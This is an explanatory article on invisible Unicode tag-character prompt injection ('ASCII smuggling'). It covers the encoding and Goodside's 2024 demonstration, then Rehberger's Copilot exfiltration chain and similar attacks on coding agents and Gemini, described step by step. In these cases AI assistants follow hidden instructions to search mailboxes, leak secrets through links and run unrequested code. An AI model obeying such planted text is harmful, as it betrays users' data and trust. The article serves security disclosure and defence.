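# Invisible Unicode tag-character prompt injection: Riley Goodside's January 2024 finding and the ASCII smuggling attacks that followed

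## Goodside's discovery and how the invisible text works

Invisible prompt injection hides instructions for an AI language model inside text that looks harmless to a person. The best-known version writes the instructions in Unicode "tag" characters, a little-used set that mirrors the English alphabet and that most software does not display. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer already known for publicising attacks on language models, demonstrated it on Twitter in January 2024, showing that ChatGPT had followed an instruction hidden in pasted text.

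The trick is a form of *prompt injection*, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the text it should work on as a single stream, with nothing that reliably separates them. Robust Intelligence's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* (2024) gives the example of a translation service. The developer's prompt asks for a translation from English into French, and the program adds the customer's text below it. If that text tells the model to disregard the line above and print a taunt, the model may well do so. The company Preamble reported this weakness privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and Goodside drew public attention to it later that year.

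In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email, document or web page that the model reads for the user, who is the victim, rather than sending them to the model directly. Goodside's case falls somewhere between direct and indirect injection because the user pastes the text in by hand, but someone else may have prepared it.

People reading a text could notice a prompt injection in it. An order to ignore earlier instructions, for example, looks odd in the middle of a product review. Some early attacks hid the order in white letters on a white background, but this only works where text can be coloured. Tag characters are invisible plain text, so they can go in any field that accepts plain text.

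### An alphabet for software

The tag characters date from a 1990s debate over how plain text should record its language, which multilingual spell-checkers and speech synthesisers need to know. Some engineers wanted to keep this information outside the text, while others wanted a lightweight way to include it. A participant in *For v3*, a later thread on a mailing list about internet standards, recalled that the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, proposed the tag characters to head off a worse scheme that encoded language information in byte sequences normal text never uses. The Consortium deliberately put the tags in a remote region of Unicode, where each one takes four bytes, as a hint that it did not really recommend them.

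*Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* (Whistler and Adams, 1999) set out the design, which had 97 characters: copies of the 94 printable ASCII characters and the space, plus one character to announce a language tag and one to cancel it. (ASCII is a 128-character code for English letters, digits and punctuation.) To mark a passage as Japanese, a program would insert the announcing character and then the tag versions of "j" and "a".

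Whistler and Adams wanted software to find or skip the tags with trivial code, so they ruled that a tag character could never double as ordinary text. Tag characters would be invisible, and programs that did not understand them should leave them unchanged. They chose the character codes so that a programmer looking at raw data in a debugger could still make out the letters. Together, these choices nearly specify a hidden channel, although nobody in 1999 had in mind a reader that would follow instructions hidden this way. Whistler and Adams did provide for a "TagPhobic" program, which recognises the characters and strips them out. They reported no known security issues.

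Hardly anyone adopted the system. The Consortium added the characters in version 3.1 of the standard, in 2001, but "strongly discouraged" their use, according to a message in *Language tags*, a thread on a GNOME mailing list. By October 2002, a proposal to deprecate them was first on the Consortium's list of issues for public review. *In defense of Plane 14 language tags* (Ewell, 2002) argued for keeping them, and they were not deprecated until version 5.1, in 2008. The original designers helped write *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (Whistler, Adams and colleagues, 2010), which called their proposal "an idea whose time never quite came" and said that dropping it should improve internet security, if it had any effect on it.

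The Unicode Consortium later revived the tag characters for emoji. By its account, version 8.0 of Unicode lifted the deprecation from all but two of them in anticipation of some other use, and version 9.0 restored the cancel character. Only the character that once announced a language tag remains deprecated. Version 9.0 also gave the set a new use in flags for places without their own country code, which in practice means England, Scotland and Wales. The flag of England is a black flag emoji followed by tag characters spelling "gbeng" and then the cancel character. Software that supports this convention converts the tags to ordinary letters, looks up the region and draws the flag. Other software shows a plain black flag, as the Consortium explains in its emoji standard.

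By 2024, the tag characters were a legitimate part of Unicode with one small use, and a program that deleted all of them would break three flag emoji.

### One addition

Unicode assigns every character a number, its *code point*, written U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base sixteen, in which A to F stand for ten to fifteen). ASCII occupies the first 128 numbers. The Tags block runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F, which is also 128 places, and it lines up with ASCII position by position. The whole encoding is therefore one sum, in hexadecimal:

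tag code point = E0000 + ASCII code

The word "Hi" can be hidden by adding E0000 to the hexadecimal ASCII code of each letter. Capital H is 48 and small i is 69, so the hidden version is U+E0048 U+E0069. The Unicode Consortium's chart *Tags* (2024) lists these characters as TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER H and TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER I. Subtracting E0000 recovers the word, and software that draws the flag of England does the same subtraction.

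Computers mostly store and send code points in a format called UTF-8, which turns each tag character into four bytes:

| Letter | ASCII code | Tag character | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 48 | U+E0048 | F3 A0 81 88 |
| i | 69 | U+E0069 | F3 A0 81 A9 |

Every tag character in the block starts with the bytes F3 A0, so the last two bytes identify the character. The third byte is 81 for every letter, and 80 for the space, the digits and most punctuation. For a letter, the last byte is the ASCII code plus 40 in hexadecimal, so 48 becomes 88 and 69 becomes A9. A decoder also needs the third byte because a hidden "a" and a hidden exclamation mark both end in A1.

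Tag characters are usually invisible because a program displays text by drawing a shape for each code point, and for these there is usually nothing to draw. According to the Consortium's emoji standard, software that doesn't recognize tags shows any run of them as invisible, "without any effect on adjacent characters". The standard advises software that does support tag sequences to mark a malformed run, such as one with no emoji in front, with a symbol for a missing image. Software that followed this advice would reveal the presence of a hidden sentence.

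*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives a harmless example, a file with the words "Language Log" in tag characters between two square brackets. Readers using Chrome on a Mac saw an empty pair of brackets, though the file held 51 bytes. Several readers on Windows saw gibberish because their browsers happened to guess the wrong encoding. Mark Liberman replied that he thought gibberish would be the safer behaviour anyway.

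A language model receives the stored character codes rather than the text as displayed on a screen. Its *tokenizer*, the component that cuts text into the units the model processes, receives every code that a filter hasn't already removed. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting because the clipboard carries code points, not a picture of the text. Croft reports in *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks* that they also survive export to PDF.

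### The post of 11 January 2024

Protect AI's *Advancing LLM Adoption and Enhancing Security Against Invisible Prompt Injections* (2024) identifies Goodside as a staff prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI and breaks the demonstration into three parts. It opened with an ordinary question about some pasted text. The visible part of that text came next and was innocuous clutter, like that produced by a string of emoji or "Zalgo" writing (letters with many stacked accents). A run of tag characters followed, containing the real instruction.

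The user saw a question and some junk, and would have expected ChatGPT to explain the junk. Instead, ChatGPT called DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and produced a picture, even though the visible text contained no request for one. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described the result three days later in *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

The surprise drawing was harmless, but it showed that ChatGPT would follow the hidden text instead of answering the visible question. The hidden text also triggered a tool, which is more serious than changing the wording of a reply. DALL-E is among the least dangerous tools an assistant can have, while others can search a mailbox.

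The public evidence from January 2024 covers two products. Goodside's own post covers ChatGPT running GPT-4. The evidence for Grok, the chatbot built into Twitter, is thinner, since it comes from a Twitter user's report relayed by Robust Intelligence. In an October 2024 interview quoted by Language Log, Joseph Thacker, a security researcher who worked on the technique from the start, said that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus could both interpret the tags, but Anthropic had not yet released Opus when Goodside posted.

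Protect AI also repeated the attack through OpenAI's API in early 2024. A prompt written entirely in tag characters still worked, but when a prompt mixed hidden and visible text, the model ignored the hidden part. Protect AI interpreted this as a sign of a patch. If so, the patch addressed the more important case, because a victim who pastes in poisoned text nearly always includes visible text too.

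These reports show that the attack could work on a leading model, but not how often it worked or how much models differed. Measurements of that came in 2025 and 2026.

### Why a model can read it

Rehberger's post suggested that the training data had contained such characters and that "now tokenizers can deal with them". According to Robust Intelligence, Rich Harang, another security researcher, said that the tokenizer splits the hidden text back into tags and original characters, and that the model then attends only to the meaningful characters. OffSecML, a wiki of attacks on machine-learning systems, describes the result as an alternating sequence of tags and letters.

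Each hidden letter is a single code point, with no ordinary letter inside it for the tokenizer to extract, so that picture is not literally correct. But it is close to what happens, as a later experiment shows. In *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, Yeung (2026) ran a hidden sentence through DeepSeek's tokenizer. Tokenizers have units for common words and word fragments, and use single-byte units for rarer text. Tag characters are rare, so each one became three or four tokens. The first two were the same every time, and the rest changed with the letter. Yeung interprets this as the model relying on the final two bytes, and DeepSeek's chatbot did follow the hidden sentence.

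The model therefore receives an ordinary sentence in a very weak cipher. The letters keep their usual order, and each appears as the same prefix followed by a fixed code for that letter.

The tokenizer explains how the letters arrive intact, but not why the model treats a particular byte as an H. The model has to learn that mapping in training, and Rehberger's guess accounts for this part.

It is still a guess. Rehberger did not point to any training text containing hidden sentences, and it isn't obvious where a lot of it would have come from. The three common flags spell "gbeng", "gbsct" and "gbwls", which together use nine lowercase letters. If a model reads whole English sentences in tag characters, either its training data included the other letters elsewhere (tables of Unicode characters are one candidate) or it extended the pattern from the letters in its data, which the constant offset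 from ASCII would make easier. Training the same model twice, with and without tag characters in its data, would help a lot in deciding between these. Neither explanation came with such an experiment.

Rehberger later compared tag characters with other invisible encodings in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*. Models often interpret tag characters directly as instructions, whereas with other encodings an attacker can fall back on telling the model how to decode the text. This difference could arise largely because tag characters resemble ASCII, or because training data contains more of them than of other kinds of hidden text. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

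For the attack to work, the model must also act on the hidden sentence, and a model could decode it perfectly without doing so. ChatGPT acted on it because of the general weakness behind all prompt injection, which has nothing to do with Unicode.

### The first days

Other researchers turned the post into tools almost at once. Thacker, who goes by "rez0", published a Python script for hiding any sentence in tag characters, and an analysis that Rehberger recommended to readers. By Croft's account, Thacker has more than a thousand confirmed vulnerability reports. Such a script needs little code because it only adds the same number to each character's code point. Early in 2024, Thacker also built a web page, the Invisible Prompt Injection Playground, which let people do the conversion without programming. According to Protect AI, Thacker considered the discovery one of the most significant security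 concerns since prompt injection itself.

Kai Greshake, also a security researcher, saw that a model that can read tag characters can also write them, so an answer that looks normal may contain hidden text. Hidden output turned out to be more consequential than hidden input, as Rehberger later used it to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

On 14 January Rehberger released ASCII Smuggler, a web page that converts text into tag characters and back. Rehberger called it quite basic and warned that it might have bugs. It was as useful to defenders as to attackers, because anyone could paste in a suspicious passage and see any hidden text. Rehberger also published a customised version of ChatGPT to prove Greshake's point. The user typed some text, and the chatbot printed it invisibly between the words START and END. Copying the apparently blank space into ASCII Smuggler made the text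 visible again.

Rehberger's post also described a weakness in a common safeguard, the "human in the loop", in which a person checks what an AI system is about to do. People approve, forward and copy text based on what they can see, so they can miss instructions hidden in tag characters and pass them to a model themselves, for example by pasting a colleague's message into a chatbot. Rehberger listed websites, PDF documents and databases as other places to hide instructions, and advised developers to filter tag characters out of both a model's input and its output. A couple of weeks later, in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, Rehberger gave the wider technique its lasting name, *ASCII smuggling*, which means using tag characters to carry hidden text into or out of a model.

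The developer Shadow0ps claims to have written a script for this before Goodside's post. Shadow0ps (2024) posted the script, *Converts ASCII Prompts to Unicode Generating “Invisible” Prompts*, on GitHub on 12 January, the day after Goodside's post. In comments at the top of the file, the developer dates the first version to September 2023 and explains that it was held back as too valuable to attackers, given the defences then available. This may well be true, since the trick is simple enough for several people to have found it independently. But GitHub records only the January date for the script, and the developer typed the earlier one into the file by hand, so it can't be verified from the file alone. In the same comments, the developer congratulates Goodside and Thacker on "the discovery".

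Yeung also dates Goodside's discovery to 2023, which looks like a mistake. Robust Intelligence dates it to 11 January 2024 and links to the post, and Rehberger wrote on 14 January that it had appeared "a few days ago". In his slides for a later talk, Embrace The Red's *New Important Instructions*, Rehberger names Goodside as the original finder.

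## The Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit, January to August 2024

Goodside's demonstration used tag characters to hide instructions in a model's input. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger was using them to hide stolen data in the output of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Copilot can read the emails, documents and chats that its user can read. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a later attack on the same product.

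Copilot showed its answer on the victim's screen and could not send emails by itself. An attacker who got instructions in front of Copilot therefore also needed a means of *exfiltration*, a way to move private data from that screen to a server elsewhere.

### Why the attack used a link

Until 2023, images were an easy way to get stolen text out of a chatbot. Chatbots commonly write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the chat window converts into a web page. An attacker could make the model include an image whose address was on the attacker's server, with the stolen text added to the end of the address. The browser would immediately request the image, sending the text to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

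Rehberger had used this method against Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, with instructions planted on a web page. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger reported the problem on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. As far as Rehberger could tell, the fix relied at least partly on a Content Security Policy, a website's list of servers from which the browser may load content. The new list allowed images from only four Bing addresses, so the browser would no longer request images from the attacker's server.

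Such a list controls what a page loads automatically, but it doesn't stop a user from clicking a link. Rehberger had already reported an attack of this kind to Amazon in December 2023. Instructions in an uploaded file could make Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, display a "Sign In" link whose address contained a summary of the user's messages. Amazon responded by replacing web addresses with a short notice, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*.

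The Copilot exploit used ASCII smuggling to hide data in a link's address. A careful user might be suspicious of an address with sales figures spelled out in it, but figures written in tag characters take up no visible space, so the address looks short and ordinary.

The link did not hide the data completely. Rehberger put a sample link in the write-up of the exploit, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, and told readers to hover over it to see that something was wrong. Web addresses can carry only ASCII, so a browser rewrites each byte of a tag character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. Each hidden letter has four bytes, so it adds twelve characters to the address the browser requests, and a six-character login code would add 72. Few people check the full address before clicking, but a user who did might well notice the extra characters.

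### From one email to the rest of the mailbox

The attack began with an email or shared document that contained instructions for Copilot. The victim only had to ask Copilot about it, for example by requesting its key points. The exploit needed hidden text only in Copilot's output. The instructions were visible in Rehberger's demonstration, though an attacker could have hidden them too.

Rehberger expected Copilot to follow the instructions, since earlier tests had already made it introduce itself as a scammer called "Microsoft Defender for Copirate". He was surprised that the instructions could also make Copilot search for other emails and documents without asking the user, which he calls *automatic tool invocation*. This let an attacker reach messages that the user hadn't opened or mentioned, in addition to distorting what Copilot said about the attacker's own email or stealing what was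 already in the conversation.

Copilot then rewrote the body of the email it had found as invisible tag characters and added them to the end of an address on Rehberger's server. It showed the user this link with a reminder to click for details. When the user clicked, the browser sent the whole address to the server, including the invisible characters. Rehberger could then recover the email with the ASCII Smuggler web page.

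An attacker could also put the stolen text in a "mailto" link, which opens a new email to a given address. Rehberger found that some email programs would send the hidden text with the message.

The malicious email included a worked example of the encoding, a link with the sentence "hello, today is a good day" hidden in it. Language models often perform a task better after seeing an example in the prompt, and Rehberger added this one to improve Copilot's encoding. Accuracy matters more in writing tag characters than in reading them, because a model can misread one letter of a hidden instruction and still understand it, but one wrong character makes a login code useless. The example sentence uses only eleven different letters and no digits, so Copilot must have learned the rest in training or worked them out from the pattern. The sentence was only sample data, although Asokan (2024), in *Microsoft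 Copilot Fixes ASCII Smuggling Vulnerability*, described it as a disguise for the link.

An attacker could also aim the email at one person. Copilot has access to its user's name, job title and manager, so the instructions can depend on who is using it. In an experiment described in Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*, Rehberger sent three people the same email, a biography of Albert Einstein with different instructions for each of them. Copilot greeted one as "Copirate" and told another that access was denied. It gave the third a summary in which the University of Washington had replaced Einstein's Swiss university. Rehberger listed such conditions as an optional part of the data-theft exploit. They would let an attacker email a whole department and have the instructions take effect only when, say, the finance director asked for a summary.

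### Seven months of disclosure

Rehberger had spent many years at Microsoft, according to SC Media's *‘ASCII Smuggling’ attack exposes sensitive Microsoft Copilot data*. On 17 January 2024, six days after Goodside's post, he told the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling. MSRC closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger objected that the severity would not be low if the flaw were part of a longer exploit, but got no reply.

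He then built the longer exploit and, on 10 February, opened a new report with a complete demonstration, in which Copilot found confidential sales figures and leaked them through a link. Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. On 14 March he shared a version that stole login codes for Slack, the workplace chat service, from the victim's mailbox.

The login codes showed the danger more clearly than the sales figures did, because a stolen code can give an attacker access to another system. An attacker who already had a victim's password could try to sign in, wait for the code to arrive by email and have Copilot fetch it. Such codes usually expire quickly, so the victim would have to ask Copilot about the malicious email and click the link at about the right time. Stealing codes is therefore less practical than stealing documents.

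Rehberger's timeline suggests that the sales-figures demonstration led Microsoft to reconsider, since Microsoft had opened its case a month before it saw the demonstration with Slack login codes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* suggests instead that demonstrations such as the theft of login codes changed Microsoft's mind.

The repair took longer than either side had planned. Rehberger intended to present the exploit in April at HackSpaceCon, a security conference, but Microsoft asked for time until the end of May, and he agreed to leave it out of his talk. In mid-May MSRC was still working on what it called a comprehensive fix. By 2 July Rehberger had tried the exploit again and found that it no longer worked. At Microsoft's request, he shared a draft of his write-up on 31 July, and MSRC replied on 22 August without raising any concerns.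 He presented the exploit on 24 August at HITCON, a security conference in Taiwan, and published the post on 26 August.

### How serious was the original flaw?

Microsoft did not publicly explain the low rating, but its rules for AI flaws suggest possible reasons. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) set out those rules five months before Rehberger's first report. Under them, the ability to inject a prompt is "not in itself a vulnerability", and the severity of a manipulated response depends on what the product does with it. The January report concerned Copilot's handling of invisible text, which leaks nothing by itself because the text stays on the user's screen. To steal anything, the attacker also needs a successful prompt injection, a search of the mailbox and a link that the user clicks.

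The Amazon case gives some further support for the low rating, since a link there could leak data without any tag characters. Most of the harm in the Copilot exploit came from the search and the link. If Microsoft had only removed tag characters from Copilot, an attacker could still have put the stolen email into a link in ordinary letters and hoped that the user would click without looking.

Rehberger objected that attackers combine flaws, so a flaw's rating should reflect what it makes possible alongside others. A person could have stopped the theft only by not clicking, and the hidden text removed the most obvious warning sign, so the click was a weaker safeguard than the low rating suggests.

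Microsoft accepts a similar argument for Windows. When a Windows flaw combines with by-design behaviour to produce a more serious kind of flaw, Microsoft rates it as the more serious kind. Copilot's automatic searches and clickable links look like by-design behaviour, but the Windows rules don't cover AI products, and the AI rules have no equivalent sentence.

Microsoft's severity table for AI systems shows how much more serious the complete chain made the case. In a version from November 2024, Microsoft rated prompt injection that steals another user's data as "Critical" if it needs no action from the user and "Important" if it needs one or more clicks. It treated an attacker's ability only to influence the output as a content issue, which it assesses separately. The table may have been different in January, but if it was similar, the first report fell outside the security ratings or near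 the bottom of them, and the February report qualified as "Important", one level below the top.

The low rating was therefore defensible for the January report alone, but harder to defend after Rehberger objected the next day. The other parts of the exploit chain were features of Microsoft's own product, so Microsoft was better placed than an outsider to see how they would combine. But the company didn't open a case until Rehberger had built the whole attack.

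Microsoft gave a similar answer about the three-recipient experiment, saying it did not need immediate servicing. Rehberger objected less to this because he thought there wasn't much Microsoft could do about it.

### What Microsoft changed

Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop interpreting or displaying tag characters. He also advised Microsoft not to let Copilot use tools automatically while prompt injection had no fix, and ideally not to let it display clickable links. Asokan presents these as precautions for Copilot's users, but most were changes only Microsoft could have made.

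Rehberger wrote in August that Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying links a few months earlier. Without a link to click, the exploit would have failed even if Copilot still searched the mailbox and encoded what it found. He could not tell whether Microsoft had adopted his other recommendations.

Even the change to links is unclear. In his account of the Amazon flaw, which Amazon had fixed by the end of December 2023, Rehberger mentioned that Microsoft 365's chat assistant was already replacing links with a notice that it had removed a web address for privacy reasons. Yet his February exploit produced a working link. The early filter may have missed some kinds of link or covered only some of the places where Copilot appears, so the 2024 fix may have extended that filter rather than introduced a new one.

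Rehberger asked MSRC to share details of the fix so other companies could learn from it, but received no answer. Asokan reported that Microsoft had told Rehberger the flaw was fixed but had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

Microsoft came closest to an explanation a year later, in a general account of its defences. Microsoft (2025) described clickable links as a way to steal data and said that it had blocked "the generation of certain untrusted links". It credited Rehberger with an earlier report about images but did not mention the 2024 exploit. It also said that it puts so much effort into blocking known ways to steal data because ordinary software can do this every time, whereas reliably detecting every prompt injection is still an open research problem. By that reasoning, removing links was a reasonable repair, because it protected users even when Copilot had followed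 an attacker's instructions.

Such a repair works only if it covers every way data can leave. Willison (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that by 2025 Copilot displayed ordinary Markdown links only if they led to approved internal destinations. Aim Security got past that filter by using less common syntax for links and images, and extracted data without a click. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft fixed this flaw in May 2025 and said there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

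Microsoft does not appear to have made a similar statement about the 2024 exploit. Infosecurity Magazine, SC Media and Asokan describe only Rehberger's demonstrations and report no theft by anyone else. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data*, an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, calls the exploit a "realized" attack that led to unauthorised data theft, but it identifies no victim or attacker and seems to misreport the demonstrations as a crime. There is no good evidence that criminals used the exploit before July 2024, but an attack could have gone unnoticed, since a victim would have seen only an ordinary link and outsiders could not inspect Copilot's logs.

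When Rehberger announced the fix, he pointed out that prompt injection was still possible. That same month, Michael Bargury presented further attacks on Copilot at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes one in which a request to summarise an email containing hidden text triggered the theft of data.

Copilot also kept searching automatically. In October 2025 Rehberger reported another set of flaws, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. A user opened a malicious Word document and typed only "hi there". Copilot searched the mailbox for an email containing a code, much as it had in 2024, and put the email's contents into the address of a font on Rehberger's server. When the browser tried to load the font, it sent the contents to his server without a click or invisible text. Microsoft blocked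 this route on 5 March 2026.

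## Which vendors blocked tag characters and which did not, 2024 to 2026

*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) dates Microsoft's fix for Copilot to July 2024. The fix covered only that product, and many other applications used models that could read tag characters. The companies behind those models could remove the characters before any text reached the model, or leave that to each application's developers.

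Most AI products send text to a model that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another vendor runs, using an API, a connection for programs rather than people. Filtering at the API therefore protects every product built on the model, while an application's own filter protects only that application. The vendors' own chatbots are also applications, which has caused a good deal of confusion about Claude.

### Who should remove the characters?

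The main argument for filtering at the API is that the vendor can do the work once. If the vendor passes tag characters through, every new application is vulnerable until its developer hears about the problem and writes a filter. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger argued that Google's failure to filter at the model or API level exposed everything built on its Gemini models. Developers who do write a filter can also get it wrong. The AWS guide *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows how an attacker could get a tag character past a Java filter that people often recommend online.

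One argument against blocking tag characters at the API is that some applications need them. Robust Intelligence pointed out in March 2024 that stripping them can delete flag emoji. Only three flags are affected, but vendors don't know what their customers' text is for. Silent deletion would interfere with the work of a customer who was analysing football fans' posts or inspecting suspicious files for hidden text. Application developers also know more about each piece of text, such as whether it came from the user or from a stranger's email, and they control the screen, so they are the ones who can show a warning. Some vendors also couldn't enforce an API filter on everyone who uses their models. DeepSeek, for example, publishes models for anyone to download, and people who run their own copies never use its API.

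These are good reasons to let some developers receive tag characters, but weak reasons to send them to everybody. A vendor could strip the characters by default and let the few developers who work with flags or hidden text switch the filter off. The rest, many of whom have never heard of the Tags block, wouldn't have to do anything. Even AWS, which puts the filter in the application, thinks losing a few flags won't affect most important business uses.

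### Three early responses

OpenAI, whose product Goodside first attacked, became the clearest example of a vendor filtering tag characters centrally. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* (August 2025) that "OpenAI removes these characters" and that it seemed to be the only vendor to have dealt with them in the model or API. "Only" may be slightly too strong, because Embrace The Red had credited a few vendors with such a fix earlier that year. OpenAI does not appear to have described the filter publicly, so it is hard to date. The apparent patch that Protect AI noticed in early 2024 may have been a first version.

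Rehberger told all the major vendors, most of them by about April 2024, that their models followed hidden text. Anthropic saw no security impact, and in 2025 Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* that the company still did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Anthropic may have reasoned, much as Microsoft did about prompt injection in general, that any harm depends on what an application lets the model do next. If a model could reliably resist malicious instructions, it would not need separate protection against invisible ones.

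No model resists them reliably, though, and the same advisory shows how much an application may let Claude do. Its example uses a connector between Claude and Slack built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. A developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that reads and edits software projects and can run commands), to analyse a source file. Hidden text in the file makes the agent open another file, where the developer keeps passwords and keys, and post a link containing them to Slack. Slack then fetches the link to build a preview, which sends the secrets to the attacker. As in the Copilot exploit, the hidden text is only one part of the attack, but it keeps the developer from seeing anything wrong.

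Rehberger reported the behaviour in Google's Gemini models on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. The models weren't very good at following hidden text at the time, so the bug may have looked minor. Embrace The Red reports that this changed sharply with Gemini 2.5 in 2025, when the models began to follow such instructions frequently. Google had left the characters in its models' input, and the models had become better at reading them. A vendor that rates this flaw by what its current model can do may therefore underrate it, because the next model may follow the same hidden text more often.

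### Three coding agents in August 2025

Tag-character attacks are more dangerous against coding agents because they can run commands and often read text written by strangers. Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs series, published in August 2025, included such attacks on agents from Google, Sourcegraph and Amazon.

Google's agent, Jules, can take its tasks from GitHub, a website where developers share code. People use GitHub "issues" to report bugs and request changes, and on a public project the writer may be a stranger. Rehberger wrote an issue with a visible request for a harmless comment in the program and hidden instructions to add a function, then compile and run the result. Jules drew up a plan and carried it out without waiting for the user's approval, adding the function and running the code.

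A new feature made the attack even easier. Developers could now assign an issue to Jules by tagging it, and Jules would copy the whole text, including the invisible part. Rehberger tried this on 15 August and again found the hidden instructions in Jules's plan. The plan was also the best chance of catching the attack, because Jules described the extra function and commands there in visible text. A user who expanded and read each step could have noticed that nobody had asked for them. Rehberger added that the model did not always pick up invisible instructions.

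He had reported the Jules case on 26 May 2025. Google later moved Jules from beta to general availability, apparently without a fix. At Google's request, he shared his write-ups a week before publication, but he had heard nothing about a fix when he published them. By then, almost 18 months had passed since Google accepted the original report.

Sourcegraph, a much smaller company, acted faster. It began cleaning the input to its agent, Amp, soon after Rehberger reported a flaw on 14 June 2025. Embrace The Red calls the change "a simple and effective fix". In Rehberger's demonstration, hidden text made Amp search the developer's computer for a secret key, add it to a web address and open the address. Models often refuse to put a key into an address when asked outright, so Rehberger described the search without telling the agent what it was looking for. The attack was also more reliable when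 a short visible phrase just before the hidden text told the agent to act on it at once.

Amazon Q Developer, an agent that works inside the code editor VS Code, had more than a million downloads and ran on Claude. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how hidden text steered the agent when it read a file containing it. An attacker who combined this with a separate flaw in the agent's use of a file-search command could run any program on the developer's machine. Claude sometimes refused the invisible instructions, but here too a visible phrase helped the attack succeed, this time by telling Claude to decode the text that followed.

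Rehberger reported the problem on 5 July 2025 to an email address on the project's GitHub page, and AWS directed him to its programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The programme didn't cover Amazon's AI products, so he waited a few days while the company added them. AWS told him on 8 August that it had resolved the problem. It did not plan to issue a public advisory or a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a known flaw, so users had little way of learning that they should update.

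Rehberger did not expect Anthropic to change Claude, and concluded that developers who build on it must filter out tag characters themselves. Sourcegraph and Amazon showed that this can be done within weeks. But both acted only after a researcher had attacked their product and reported the flaw, and researchers can't do that for every application.

AWS both makes applications and sells other companies access to models through a service called Bedrock. It could filter tag characters for all Bedrock customers, but its guide leaves the decision to them. They can strip the characters with AWS's sample code or detect them with a Bedrock feature called Guardrails. AWS warns that Guardrails blocks a message instead of cleaning it, and advises customers to check that it doesn't block harmless text too.

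### Google and the calendar invitation

The next report to Google concerned its personal assistant, Gemini. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tried ASCII smuggling on several leading chatbots. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Outsiders see only a chatbot's answer, so they can't easily tell whether the product strips hidden text or the model receives the text and ignores it.

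Markopoulos, who writes as vict0ni, then turned to Google Calendar, which Gemini can read for its user. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an invitation. Markopoulos describes an event whose title appeared in the calendar as just "Meeting". When Gemini read the title out, it included hidden text saying that the meeting was optional. Other hidden text replaced the description, the meeting link and the organiser. In one test, the hidden text named Barack Obama as the organiser and included an instruction not to mention the real sender's address.

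FireTail reported this to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google answered that it would take "no action". Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (8 October 2025) explains that Google considered it social engineering, which means deceiving a person rather than breaking into a system, and left the responsibility with the user.

This argument has some merit. The invitation steals nothing unless the user believes what Gemini reports and acts on it, for example by opening the false link. A scammer can also write a visible false name in an ordinary invitation, and few people would call that a flaw in Google Calendar.

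Looking carefully at an invitation doesn't protect users from this attack, as it can with ordinary social engineering. The calendar shows a harmless event, and the false details come from Gemini, an assistant that Google supplies and encourages people to trust. The victim doesn't have to accept the invitation. Markopoulos wrote that Gemini takes in the hidden text just by receiving the event, though the demonstrations depend on the user hearing or reading Gemini's account of it. Only Google can change what Gemini receives from the calendar, so it seems wrong to leave the problem with the user.

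Google's label fits Jules even less well. The agent ran a stranger's code because of text in an issue, and the user never had to believe a false statement.

Google does treat indirect prompt injection as its responsibility, and has described continuous work to protect its office products from it by making its models more resistant and searching for new kinds of attack. Hidden text in a calendar event looks like a clear example of such an attack. Google may have thought that its broader defences would deal with it, or that this demonstration did too little damage to count.

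Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* covers the reverse attack, in which a web page shows the user a dangerous command while an AI assistant reads harmless text and may call the page safe. Most vendors similarly rejected the report of this attack as outside the scope of AI model security. Microsoft and Google accepted it, but Google later lowered its initial high rating and closed the case.

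Press coverage of the Gemini case muddled some facts. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes the hidden text as white letters of zero size, which is an older trick. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned*, another AI-generated entry in its database, classes the case as an incident that had directly caused harm, but the same entry labels SC Media's article on the case a "hazard" because nobody had reported actual harm. "Hazard" is the better label, since FireTail had only demonstrated the attack.

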